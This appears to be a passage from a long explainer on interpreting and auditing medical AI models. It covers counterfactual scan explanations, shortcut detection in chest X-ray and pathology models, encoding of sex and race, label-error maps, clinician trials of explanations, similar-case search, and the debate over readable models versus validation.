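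The same class codes can be plotted as a map. In *Active Globally Explainable Learning for Medical Images via Class Association Embedding*, which describes the first version of the method, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2023) used PCA to plot the codes of 1,000 retinal scans held out of training. Scans with drusen, small deposits under the retina, lay beside the path from normal scans to those with abnormal new blood vessels. This agrees with medical knowledge, since drusen can progress to that condition. Training separated the diagnoses but didn't dictate this arrangement. However, the scans came from different people, so they can't show one person's disease progressing, and drusen might lie in between only because they change a scan less than new vessels do.

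### Whether the classifier's answer changes

Xie and colleagues trained a separate classifier, a standard image network (ResNet50), on each of five data sets. They swapped class codes between test images and counted how often the classifier gave the intended new answer. The table compares their method with ICAM-reg, an earlier way of making altered images.

| Data set | Xie and colleagues' method | ICAM-reg |
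|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 92.3% | 60.0% |
| Brain scans, first set | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Brain scans, second set | 91.8% | 15.7% |
| Chest X-rays | 91.8% | 38.0% |
| Faces (male or female) | 98.5% | 82.2% |

These interventions change the image instead of the activations, and they show that the classifier usually responds to what the decoder changes. The eight numbers also hold most of the information needed for a diagnosis. A simple model given only the class codes classified 91% to 97% of images correctly, depending on the data set.

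The evidence that the method highlights the right part of an image is weaker. Xie and colleagues used patches of random values to cover the areas that each method marked as important, then measured how far the classifier's probability for the correct answer fell. Their method caused the largest fall on all five data sets, but sometimes by a small margin. On chest X-rays, the average fall was 0.917, compared with 0.912 for the next best method. They criticise some other methods for filling in parts of images unrealistically, yet patches of random values are no more realistic.

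The 2026 version covers more kinds of data. SIAT's *Efficient Algorithm Enables Translation of Black-box AI Models* (2026) lists photographs of the retina, scans of its blood vessels, chest X-rays, brain scans, heart tracings and measurements of gene activity. It reports that the method compressed the models' decisions into eight dimensions and lost about 1% to 3% in accuracy.

### An explanation of the classifier or of the labels

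High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the eight-number version makes the same decisions as the original model. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and the original is right for 95% of patients and the compressed version for 93%. The two versions disagree on 2% of patients if their mistakes overlap as much as possible, and on 12% if their mistakes don't overlap at all. The explanations would be least reliable for that 12%, which includes every patient the original misdiagnoses.

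A more basic problem is that the dots on the 2024 design's map are codes from the encoder rather than the classifier's embeddings. The encoder is a separate network that can learn from images and their labels without access to the classifier's internals. Xie and colleagues say that the classifier can replace the discriminator in judging the diagnosis, but this is optional. A map of these codes therefore shows what distinguishes the diagnoses in the data, which may differ from what the classifier uses.

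Two classifiers could label chest X-rays as pneumonia for different reasons. One responds to cloudy patches in the lungs. The other relies on a shortcut, a small mark left by the scanner at a hospital that supplied most of the pneumonia cases. Both the patches and the mark distinguish pneumonia images from healthy ones, so an encoder trained on the labels will probably put both in the class code. When the decoder draws a healthy version of an X-ray, it removes both, and both classifiers change their answer. A doctor who watches the patches fade would probably conclude that both classifiers had detected pneumonia, when the second had detected only the scanner's mark.

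Using the classifier during training might not solve this. If X-rays with the scanner's mark but clear lungs are rare, the discriminator may classify such an image as fake, which would train the decoder to change the patches and the mark together. Xie and colleagues designed the method to group features that tend to occur together. This makes the pictures realistic, but it also makes it harder to tell which of those features the classifier responded to.

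Someone could find out by removing the patches and the mark one at a time and running the classifier on each version, but they would have to notice the mark first. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2024), which uses a related method called StylEx, calls for people from several disciplines to help interpret such images. A radiologist would know what pneumonia looks like, while a technician might be more likely to recognise the scanner's mark.

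On whether the images help clinicians, SIAT reports that experts consistently preferred the new method's explanations by a large margin, without knowing which method had produced each one, but it gives no figures. Experts may prefer an explanation because it looks realistic or agrees with what they already believe, and neither would make it a correct account of the classifier. The pictures would be just as convincing for the classifier that relied on the scanner's mark.

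### A hypothesis and a contrast

The Pleiades study ends with the general claim that short DNA fragments from certain regions are a sign of Alzheimer's. Researchers can test this in a larger group of people without using Pleiades again. The claim will be useful if it holds up, even if Goodfire misunderstood the network. Pleiades may still detect Alzheimer's in some other way if the claim turns out to be wrong.

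An altered scan is useful only if the classifier responded to the difference that the doctor notices. This has to be checked for each patient, because the scan doesn't show anything general about the disease. The check could be quick. After 2.6 to 18.7 hours of training, depending on the data set, Xie and colleagues' software produced a highlighted image in about 25 milliseconds, compared with almost four minutes for StylEx.

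For patient A, the equivalent would be an altered version of the hospital record that brings the score below 0.5. If the altered record differed mainly in A's breathing rate, an engineer could restore every other entry to its original value and run the model again. If the alarm still did not sound, the doctor would have a specific reason to go back to the ward and count A's breaths.

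## Searching medical models for shortcuts

The pneumonia classifier that relied on a scanner's mark was a hypothetical example, but hospitals need a way to find such shortcuts in real models. A common audit starts with a map of patients' embeddings. The auditor colours the dots by diagnosis, then recolours them by hospital, scanner, sex or race. If the dots separate by scanner, the embeddings contain some information about the scanner, and the auditor has to test whether that information affects the predictions.

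Patients can cluster by hospital on the map even if the readout doesn't use that difference, so an auditor can't conclude from the clusters that the diagnosis depends on the hospital. Nor can an auditor conclude from thoroughly mixed dots that the embeddings don't reveal the hospital, because information about the hospital may lie in dimensions that the map leaves out.

### Sex and race in chest X-rays

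Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) produced an example of each situation in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They trained a network to detect 14 conditions, using two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They then used PCA and t-SNE to plot the embeddings of 3,000 CheXpert patients, of whom 1,000 identified as White, 1,000 as Asian and 1,000 as Black.

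Patients with and without disease separated clearly along the first principal component, and younger patients tended to lie with the healthy ones. Sex and race formed no obvious pattern. But a probe predicted both from the same network's embeddings, with an AUROC above 0.90 for sex and between 0.78 and 0.80 for each racial group. An auditor who looked only at the maps would have wrongly concluded that the embeddings held no information about sex or race.

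The probe's success also doesn't by itself show that the network has learned anything about race, because X-rays contain signs of race and almost any network will pass some of them on. Glocker and colleagues repeated the test on a network trained only on everyday photographs, and the probe identified race about equally well (0.77 to 0.79). Even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75.

People can't easily check for these signs by eye. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a probe did better than three experienced radiologists at reading demographic details from 480 chest X-rays. Body size doesn't explain them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55.

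Glocker and colleagues trained another network to predict sex and race alongside disease, to see what strong encoding of both looks like. In this network, the first principal component mainly separated patients by sex, the second by disease, and the third and fourth by race. But the network detected disease about as well as before, and plots of its disease scores showed no obvious pattern by sex or race. Statistical tests found some differences in those scores between groups, so the network may not have ignored sex and race entirely. Still, someone judging by the map alone would greatly overestimate their importance.

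*Development of an artificial intelligence-based method*, a study of heart disease in dogs, used t-SNE and UMAP to make maps of chest X-rays, which placed intermediate cases between mild and severe ones. The researchers took this to confirm that differences in how the X-rays were taken did not dominate what the network had learned. The order of the stages can't establish that, because a network that detected the type of scanner could produce much the same order if clinics with one type saw most of the sicker dogs.

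### Comparing similar patients

A model may make more mistakes on one group only because the group's members differ in age or illness. Suppose a model misses disease in 30% of ill patients under 50 and 15% of older ones, whatever their race. If 60% of the ill patients in one racial group are under 50, the model misses disease in 24% of that group's ill patients. In another group, where 30% are under 50, it misses 19.5%. The gap disappears if the auditor compares patients of the same age.

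Glocker and colleagues did this by redrawing their test patients at random so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. They set each alarm threshold to give a false positive rate of 20% across all patients. For the label "no finding", a false positive is a patient with a visible problem whom the model labels as healthy. The other label in the table, pleural effusion, means fluid around the lungs.

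| CheXpert patients | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly passed as healthy, original test set | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Wrongly passed as healthy, matched test set | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Effusions detected, original test set | 77% | 78% | 71% |
| Effusions detected, matched test set | 78% | 80% | 72% |

Matching removed the first gap. A network trained on MIMIC-CXR had also wrongly passed 23% of Black patients in the original CheXpert test set, further evidence that the make-up of the test set caused the gap. The gap in detecting effusions remained. The auditor can't learn why from matching, which can correct only for characteristics in the records. If doctors had misdiagnosed one group more often, more of that group's labels would be wrong, and choosing different patients wouldn't correct for that.

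### Erasing race from the embeddings

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined a foundation model, a large network that other developers adapt to their own tasks. Its training included more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. The model's representations of X-rays from men and women differed significantly along all four principal components examined, whereas those of an ordinary network trained on CheXpert showed no significant difference between the sexes.

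Classifiers built on the foundation model also had larger gaps in performance between patient groups. The researchers scored each classifier by the share of true cases it detected minus the share of other patients it wrongly flagged. The score for "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average across groups, and the score for effusions was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients.

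The study compared only two sets of embeddings and didn't remove anything from either, so it doesn't show that the encoded sex and race caused these gaps. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the link on 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They subtracted from each embedding whatever a linear model could predict from a patient characteristic, trained a new disease classifier on the remainder, and measured how far its AUROC fell. The table gives averages over six networks, with the fall also averaged over ten findings.

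| Characteristic | AUROC of the probe | Fall in disease AUROC after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to read but made almost no difference. How strongly a characteristic correlated with a finding among the hospital's patients mattered more, and explained about half the variation in these falls. Heart failure can cause some of the findings, such as fluid around the lungs, so the dependence on it isn't necessarily a fault.

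Across nine networks, the gap in AUROC between racial groups averaged 0.069, more than 40 times the fall from erasing race. Erasing race together with the heart conditions associated with it didn't narrow the gap. A hospital that erased race from its model in this way might therefore wrongly believe it had closed the gap.

Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each erasure, so they showed that a classifier could do without race, but not whether the original one had used it. A more flexible probe could still predict race from the altered embeddings with an AUROC of 0.91. However, when they erased five of the characteristics with a non-linear method, the ranking stayed the same, with sex and race at the bottom.

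### Tissue samples grouped by hospital

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue before scanning them, and laboratories use different dyes, procedures and scanners, so their images can look obviously different. In the sample images from *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), one hospital's tissue is much more purple than another's.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly such differences shape the embeddings of ten foundation models. They collected 2,000 small patches of tissue from five medical centres and five types of cancer. Every cancer came from at least three centres, so knowing the centre didn't settle the cancer.

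The robustness index uses each patch's 50 nearest neighbours in activation space. It is the number of neighbours with the same cancer divided by the number from the same centre, with both totalled over all patches. If a patch has 20 neighbours with the same cancer and 40 from the same centre, its own ratio is 0.5. Virchow2 was the only model with an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had an index of 0.74, and its patches clustered almost perfectly by centre on a t-SNE map. A probe on Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the centre of 99.3% of patches but the cancer of only 83%.

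De Jong and colleagues tested whether this grouping caused mistakes. They used a classifier that labels each patch with the most common cancer among its nearest neighbours, then examined the neighbours responsible for each wrong answer. They limited this check to breast and colon cancer because all five centres had supplied both. If the centre didn't matter, about a fifth of these misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

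This is strong evidence against using that classifier with Phikon-v2. But a nearest-neighbour classifier responds to every difference between embeddings, whereas a readout with learned weights can give no weight to the directions that encode the centre. De Jong and colleagues found that patches misclassified because of their centre also tended to defeat a classifier with learned weights. This suggests that the centre may mislead both classifiers, though a patch with little recognisable tissue would also be difficult for both.

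A later benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes from 34 centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). It ignores neighbours that match a patch on both cancer and centre, or on neither, because they don't show which matters more. The new index is

same class, other centre / (same class, other centre + other class, same centre)

If 15 of the earlier patch's neighbours share both its cancer and its centre, 5 share only its cancer and 25 share only its centre, so its ratio is 5/30, or 0.17. An index of 0.5 now means an even balance between the two, and 1 is the best possible. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a study in which 20 models scored from 0.463 to 0.877.

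Developers can reduce the grouping. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes further training of seven models on tissue that a laboratory had stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven scanners. The training moved embeddings of the same spot under different conditions closer together and embeddings of different spots further apart. Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.470 to 0.836. The researchers used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep, which may have inflated the increase, but average performance on 38 separate cancer tasks also improved for every model.

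On PathoROB's own data, however, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier changed by no more than half a percentage point on average. Embeddings that cluster by hospital can still work well if diseases are separated within each cluster. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* varied the stains and scanners for a difficult group of tumours and found some foundation models encouragingly robust, especially when their training included a few slides with different stains. Clustering by hospital is therefore a good reason to test a model, but not enough to reject it.

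A model's probabilities need testing as well as its accuracy. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites an experiment in which scanning the same slides on different machines shifted the models' probabilities but left their AUROC largely stable. On A's ward, a shift from 0.48 to 0.52 would set off the alarm even if every patient kept the same place in the ranking.

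### The COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, researchers reported that their networks could accurately detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what they relied on. As in the earlier work, the positive and negative images came from different sources. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from one American hospital's collection of about 112,000 images.

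Neither source had both positive and negative cases, so a map couldn't have exposed the problem. Colouring the dots by source would have produced the same picture as colouring them by diagnosis. A probe for the source would also have been a probe for the disease, and nobody could have built a matched test set from these images.

DeGrave and colleagues therefore tested the networks on X-rays from Spain, where they lost half of their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish images did equally poorly in the other direction, even though their positive and negative cases came from one region. To check other explanations, the researchers tried simpler networks and, separately, counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The problem remained in both cases.

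The drop in performance showed that there was a problem but not what caused it, so DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained other networks to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and vice versa. The altered images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a doctor would expect, but often had different markers too.

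The most convincing test involved editing the images by hand. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the expected direction and by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds. A hospital could likewise change one entry in A's record, such as the type of monitor that measured A's pulse, and see whether the score changes.

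Testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works in both places, because performance won't drop. For example, the networks could recognise a patient's sex in both sets of X-rays. If men were more likely to test positive in both places, a detector could gain accuracy from sex alone and still pass the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the half that survived the outside test came from shared shortcuts.

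*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later examined four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. It found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three was BIMCV, the source of DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish cases. DeGrave and colleagues had paired those cases with negative X-rays from a different collection, and pairing can create a shortcut even if neither collection is faulty. The later tests also checked only for particular shortcuts, so they don't rule out a telltale marker.

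### A map that finds wrong labels

All these audits depend on labels, which may themselves be wrong. A team at Purdue University developed a map that can help to find the errors. Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022), in *Topological structure of complex predictions*, describe the method, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023. For images, it works roughly as follows:

1. Link each image to its nearest neighbours in activation space.
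2. Take the network's predicted probability for every class, and smooth these probabilities slightly across the links.
3. Find the class whose probability varies most, and use it to divide the images into two groups that overlap a little.
4. Break each group into pieces that have no links between them. Repeat the division on any piece that is still too large.
5. Merge very small pieces, then draw each piece as a dot. Connect two dots if their pieces share an image, and add some weaker connections so that fewer dots are isolated.

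Suppose a network predicts disease probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for five X-rays, and each X-ray is linked to the next. The map might group the first three together and the last three together. The X-ray at 0.5 belongs to both groups, so the map shows them as two connected dots. The connection marks where the network's predictions change from healthy to ill.

A viewer can follow these connections without trusting distances on the page, which a t-SNE map requires. But the analyst has to choose several settings, and some choices mix different classes together.

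In a test on everyday photographs, the map revealed seven pictures of cars labelled "cassette player". They lay close together among pictures of petrol pumps. Liu and colleagues retrained the network's last layer 100 times, and at least four of the seven stood out on the map each time. On average, the network's prediction disagreed with the label for only 1.3 of the seven, so checking only its apparent mistakes would have missed most of them. The maps also showed groups of dog photographs in which the background dominated, and these would be a sensible place to look for a shortcut.

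The medical test used the same American X-ray collection that had supplied the negative COVID-19 images. Software had labelled the images by searching radiologists' reports for disease names. Experts had re-examined 810 of the test images and found that 222 were wrongly labelled as normal or abnormal. The Purdue method uses the labels of nearby training images to estimate how likely each prediction is to be wrong, then flags any test label that conflicts with this estimate. It flagged 265 images, of which 138 were mislabelled. Checking 265 images at random would have found about 73.

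The method could therefore save radiologists time, but it couldn't replace them, because nearly half of its flags were false alarms and it missed 84 errors.

Liu and colleagues also mapped predictions about mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. In one small part of the protein, the network tended to predict harm from inserted or deleted DNA but not from changes to a single letter. When the method's estimates of error were badly wrong, the cause was often a mutation with inconclusive or conflicting laboratory results. So a suspicious area of the map may reflect uncertainty in the science rather than a fault in the network.

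### Tissue the network has never seen

Maps may also help identify samples that a network can't classify properly. A classifier trained on three kinds of tumour has to divide its probability among those three, so it may give one of them a probability of 0.9 even when the sample is something else. *Visualizing histopathologic deep learning classification and anomaly detection* (Faust, Xie and colleagues, 2018) used t-SNE to display how a network classifies tissue and to detect anomalies. A sample that falls outside the areas of the known types would be a good one to send to a pathologist.

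t-SNE can hide an outlier, so the laboratory should also measure each sample's distance from known samples in activation space.

Even that distance can mislead in pathology. When embeddings depend heavily on the stain and the scanner, ordinary tissue scanned on a new scanner may lie far from familiar samples, and a rare tumour from the usual laboratory may lie close to that laboratory's other samples. Rescanning some familiar slides on the new scanner would show how much of the distance comes from the scanner.

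## Whether explanations help clinicians, and what patients are owed

An explanation that helps an engineer find a shortcut may be no use to the doctor on A's ward, because the engineer can spend weeks on a suspicious cluster while the doctor has a few minutes and other patients to see. The only way to find out is to give clinicians the explanation and check whether their decisions improve.

### A biased model, with and without explanations

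Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known experiment of this kind in *JAMA* in 2023. They randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states to see an AI model's predictions either alone or with explanations. Each written case gave the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray of a hospital patient with acute respiratory failure. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

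Participants judged two cases without AI, and their accuracy was 73.0%. They judged six more with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a deliberate bias, such as rating pneumonia as likely in every patient aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted the regions of the X-ray that supposedly influenced the prediction most.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
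|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model caused a loss of 11.3 points, far larger than the standard model's benefit. Adding explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of that loss (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the true effect could be nothing or more than half of the loss. Explanations probably don't undo all the damage, but a useful partial benefit remains possible. A study with the same design would need about 2,100 clinicians for even a 50% chance of detecting a 2.3-point effect.

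A hospital might add explanations anyway, since accuracy was slightly higher with them for both models. But how often the model is biased matters more. If a share p of its predictions are biased, the average change in accuracy with explanations is

4.4(1 − p) − 9.1p

which is positive only if p is below about 0.33. Without explanations, the limit is about 0.20. The estimates are too imprecise to set a policy by, but a hospital clearly needs to know p, and highlighted X-rays won't provide it.

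Jabbour says in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. That is hard when the explanation is a highlighted patch. If the lower left lung is highlighted, the network may have responded to infection, to fluid or to something irrelevant in the same place.

DeGrave and colleagues did use highlighted X-rays to help find shortcuts, but they already suspected the networks, and they could compare many images and edit them to test an idea. Jabbour's participants saw one image at a time, had no particular reason to distrust the model, and had no patient to examine. The doctor on A's ward can examine the patient again, which might limit the harm, but is also more rushed than someone answering a survey.

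### Other experiments with clinicians

Better evidence is scarce. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of 51 studies as having a low risk of bias.

In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with the prediction and a map of the pixels that influenced it. The prediction raised their accuracy significantly, from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. If every surgeon read every scan, that 0.8-point gain is about seven of 875 readings. Because the conditions came in sequence, some of the improvement may have come from looking again.

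Another of the eight studies compared three kinds of explanation among 118 people. Counterfactual images scored significantly better than two highlighting methods for understanding, trust and satisfaction. This is encouraging for the altered scans that Xie and colleagues produce, but the participants weren't medical experts and these ratings don't measure diagnostic accuracy. A third study surveyed 97 clinicians, who found highlighted images easy to understand and trustworthy, but clinicians misled by a biased model might say the same.

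*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. An explanation could therefore improve accuracy just by persuading clinicians to follow the advice, and could lower accuracy in the same way when the advice is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that agreeing with wrong advice has different implications and recommend testing it.

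### Similar past cases

A doctor who looks at the dots around A on a map is, in effect, searching for similar past patients. Software can do this search directly from the embeddings. Cai, Reif and colleagues tested such a search with pathologists at Google (*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, 2019). Their system, SMILY, turns an image of tissue into a list of 128 numbers and finds the images from past patients with the closest numbers, along with their diagnoses.

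SMILY used a general-purpose image network that made no diagnosis, so the neighbours gave the pathologist material for comparison rather than an explanation of a model's decision. That aim is more modest and easier to meet. Doctors often want such material when they are unsure. One pathologist described wanting a "safety net" to check what else an image could be.

The trouble is that a network's idea of similarity may not be the doctor's. One of SMILY's users complained that a result looked nothing like the tissue they had searched for. Cai and colleagues therefore added three ways to adjust the search:

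- Crop the image to the part that matters, and search with that.
- Pick some useful results, and search with the average of their embeddings.
- Move a slider to ask for more or less of a named feature, such as fused glands.

Each slider moves the search along a direction in activation space. For each feature, two pathologists labelled 100 images, and a linear classifier found the direction that separated images with the feature from images without it. Twenty labels were enough to get nearly the same direction. If the direction for fused glands were (0, 1, 0) and an image's embedding were (2, 1, 3), setting the slider to 0.5 would move the search to (2, 1.5, 3), and the system would list the images nearest that point.

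The sliders mostly worked as intended. In 99% of comparisons, pathologists saw more of the requested feature in the results from the adjusted search, without knowing which results those were. But when another pathologist tried to guess what the slider for fused glands controlled, the guesses included three other features. At its maximum setting, that slider sometimes brought up harmless tissue with small dots that looked like fused glands.

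In the main experiment, 12 pathologists examined six images of prostate tissue that colleagues had disagreed about. Each used SMILY with its adjustment tools for three images and a plain ranked list of similar images for the other three. The table gives their average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | With adjustment tools | Plain list |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 4.7 | 3.7 |
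| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Capability of the system | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 5.6 | 2.7 |

The pathologists clearly preferred the adjustable search, but they were not significantly more accurate or more confident with it. Cai and colleagues describe this as no loss of accuracy, but 36 diagnoses with each system are weak evidence for that, since one diagnosis either way would change the accuracy by almost three percentage points. They accept that only a full clinical trial could detect subtle differences. The experiment also can't show whether similar cases help at all, because nobody made a diagnosis without a search.

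The rise in trust could be a problem. Some pathologists were reassured when each adjustment brought up more images with the diagnosis they already suspected. But the degree of gland fusion is a key difference between two grades of prostate cancer. Asking for more fusion will tend to bring up images of the higher grade whichever patient the search started from, so getting them is not evidence about this patient. One participant wondered how much of the result reflected their own opinion, and Cai and colleagues list confirmation bias as a risk.

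Other participants used the tools more sceptically. When the search kept returning an unexpected diagnosis, they wondered whether the system was wrong or they had missed something. They then cropped out the part of the image they thought was responsible and searched again. This is a small intervention like those engineers make on activations, and the pathologists could do it without knowing anything about networks. Using neighbours this way seems more promising than looking at a fixed picture, although the experiment didn't measure whether it improved diagnoses.

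### The missing trial of activation maps

No trial appears to have tested whether clinicians make better decisions with a map of a network's activations. Cai and colleagues came close when they tested SMILY, a search tool that included a scatterplot of how far each result lay from the patient's image, coloured by diagnosis, but they didn't test the scatterplot separately. Xia and colleagues tested how well people circle clusters, but their experiment didn't involve treating patients.

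A trial of maps would need to distinguish useful information from persuasion. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a suitable design. Clinicians chose insulin doses without AI, then with a suggested dose, and then with the dose and an explanation of which factors had contributed to it. In ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones, made by shuffling the factors and their contributions. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations was plausible.

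A trial could do the same with A's map. Some doctors would see A's dot in its proper place and others in a random one, and for some patients the model's score would be wrong. If doctors trusted the score just as much with a random dot, the map would be adding nothing useful. The real map would be worth having if it helped them reject wrong scores without making them reject correct ones. The trial should also include a group who get a plain list of A's nearest neighbours, which is easier to produce and avoids the distortion of a flat picture.

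### Readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models simple enough to read, which don't need a separate explanation. She objected to explanations that approximate a complicated model with a simpler one. If the simpler model agreed with the original for every patient, the hospital could use it instead. If it agrees for only 90% of patients, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and the doctor doesn't know whether patient A is one of them.

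A readable alarm for A's ward could be a points score that gives three points for a breathing rate of 25 or more, two for a pulse above 110 and two for a raised lactate level, and goes off at five. Suppose A gets five points, from breathing and pulse. If the doctor counts A's breaths and gets 18 a minute, not the 30 in the record, the doctor can correct the score to two without an engineer, an embedding or a map.

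Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, simple models are often no less accurate than complex ones when the inputs are meaningful measurements, and cites a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences that predicted rearrest about as well as a proprietary system used in American courts. Hospital records consist largely of such measurements, so it would be sensible for A's hospital to build a points score and compare it with the network on its own patients before paying for the network.

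The argument is weaker for scans, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. For images, Rudin proposes a network that classifies an image by matching parts of it to parts of training images, and shows those matches as the explanation. The network still measures similarity in activation space, so a doctor may see which two patches matched but not why. SMILY's users had this problem.

A readable model can also be wrong. A simple score could give points for the type of monitor that measured A's pulse, but anyone who read the score would see the mistake.

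### Validation instead of explanations

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have never insisted on knowing why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have often misled them. On this view, a hospital should ask for good evidence that a model is accurate and shouldn't accept a less accurate one just because it is easier to explain.

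The comparison with drugs is weak in one respect, because an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a network's input changes with the scanner, the patients and the way staff keep records. A developer therefore can't validate a model once for every hospital, as the COVID-19 detectors' failure on outside images shows. This is a good argument for more validation, but it doesn't by itself show that explanations would make up for missing validation.

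Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that explanations wouldn't help clinicians, at least with individual patients. They accept that explanations can help developers understand a model's general behaviour and look for faults. But a highlighted region shows a doctor where the network found something useful, not what it found there, and people tend to assume it found whatever they would have looked for themselves. They recommend thorough validation as a more direct way to make models safe.

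In the same year, Boris Babic and colleagues warned that explanations produced after a prediction can give doctors a false sense of understanding. The explanation may come from a different calculation than the prediction did, and two similar patients may get quite different explanations. Babic and colleagues suggested that regulators focus on evidence of safety and effectiveness, including how a system performs when its intended users operate it.

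Jabbour and colleagues' results support both warnings. However, their experiment used highlighting explanations, and the experiment with neurosurgeons used similar ones. Neither tested a readable score, or a counterfactual that an engineer had verified by running the altered record through the model, so they don't show that no explanation can help.

Even if A's score of 0.82 is accurate as a probability, the doctor also needs to know something validation doesn't show, which is whether A is one of the 82 patients in 100 who will decline or one of the other 18. An explanation is useful here only if it helps to separate the two groups. Pointing the doctor to a mistyped breathing rate would do that. Showing that A's dot is near the dots of other patients with high scores generally wouldn't, because the score already contains that information.

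The case for validation seems strongest for most hospitals, and readable models are worth trying first wherever they predict equally well. Explanations could still be worth using alongside validation, but their supporters need to show that explanations improve decisions.

Yao's proposal to use geometry to raise questions for people to investigate is compatible with this. Asking which measurements the members of a cluster share can be useful even if the map is imperfect, because a later test provides the answer. Goodfire's work on DNA fragments roughly followed this approach. But Cashman and colleagues' review suggests that people often treat the map itself as confirmation. Investigating also takes time, so the team that builds or buys the model should do it before the alarm is installed on A's ward.

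### Findings that a doctor can check

Software can instead report something the doctor can look at directly. In a concept-based model, a network first estimates how strongly a scan shows certain named findings, and a simple readout then combines those estimates into a diagnosis.

Suppose a chest X-ray scores 0.9 for cloudy lung tissue and 0.2 for fluid around the lungs, and the readout for pneumonia is

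z = 3 × cloudiness + 1 × fluid − 1.5

This gives z = 1.4, or a probability of 0.80. The radiologist can use ordinary medical skill to check the X-ray for cloudiness. If they see none, they can correct the model by setting that score to 0, which lowers z to −1.3 and the probability to 0.21.

ConceptCLIP (2026) is a large network intended for this kind of use. Like CLIP, it places images and text in a shared space. Its developers trained it on about 23 million medical images with text, and also trained it to match parts of an image to individual medical concepts in the text. It can therefore score a new image against a list of terms without anyone labeling thousands of examples of each term.

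The concept scores still come from a network, so a score may measure something besides the concept it is named after. If a scanner's mark appeared mainly on pneumonia images during training, it could raise the score for cloudiness in a patient with clear lungs. SMILY's slider for fused glands had a similar fault. But the radiologist has a good chance of catching the mistake by looking at the X-ray, even without knowing about the mark. Catching it from a map of embeddings would take much more work.

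The check is easier if the software also marks where the finding is. ReXGroundingCT (2026) is a collection of more than 3,000 chest CT scans that links findings in radiology reports to three-dimensional outlines on the scans. Developers can use it to test whether a system that reports a nodule can also locate it. A common measure of overlap is the Dice score, which is twice the volume two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes. If the expert's outline covers 100 small cubes of the scan, the software's covers 80, and they share 45, the score is 90/180, or 0.5.

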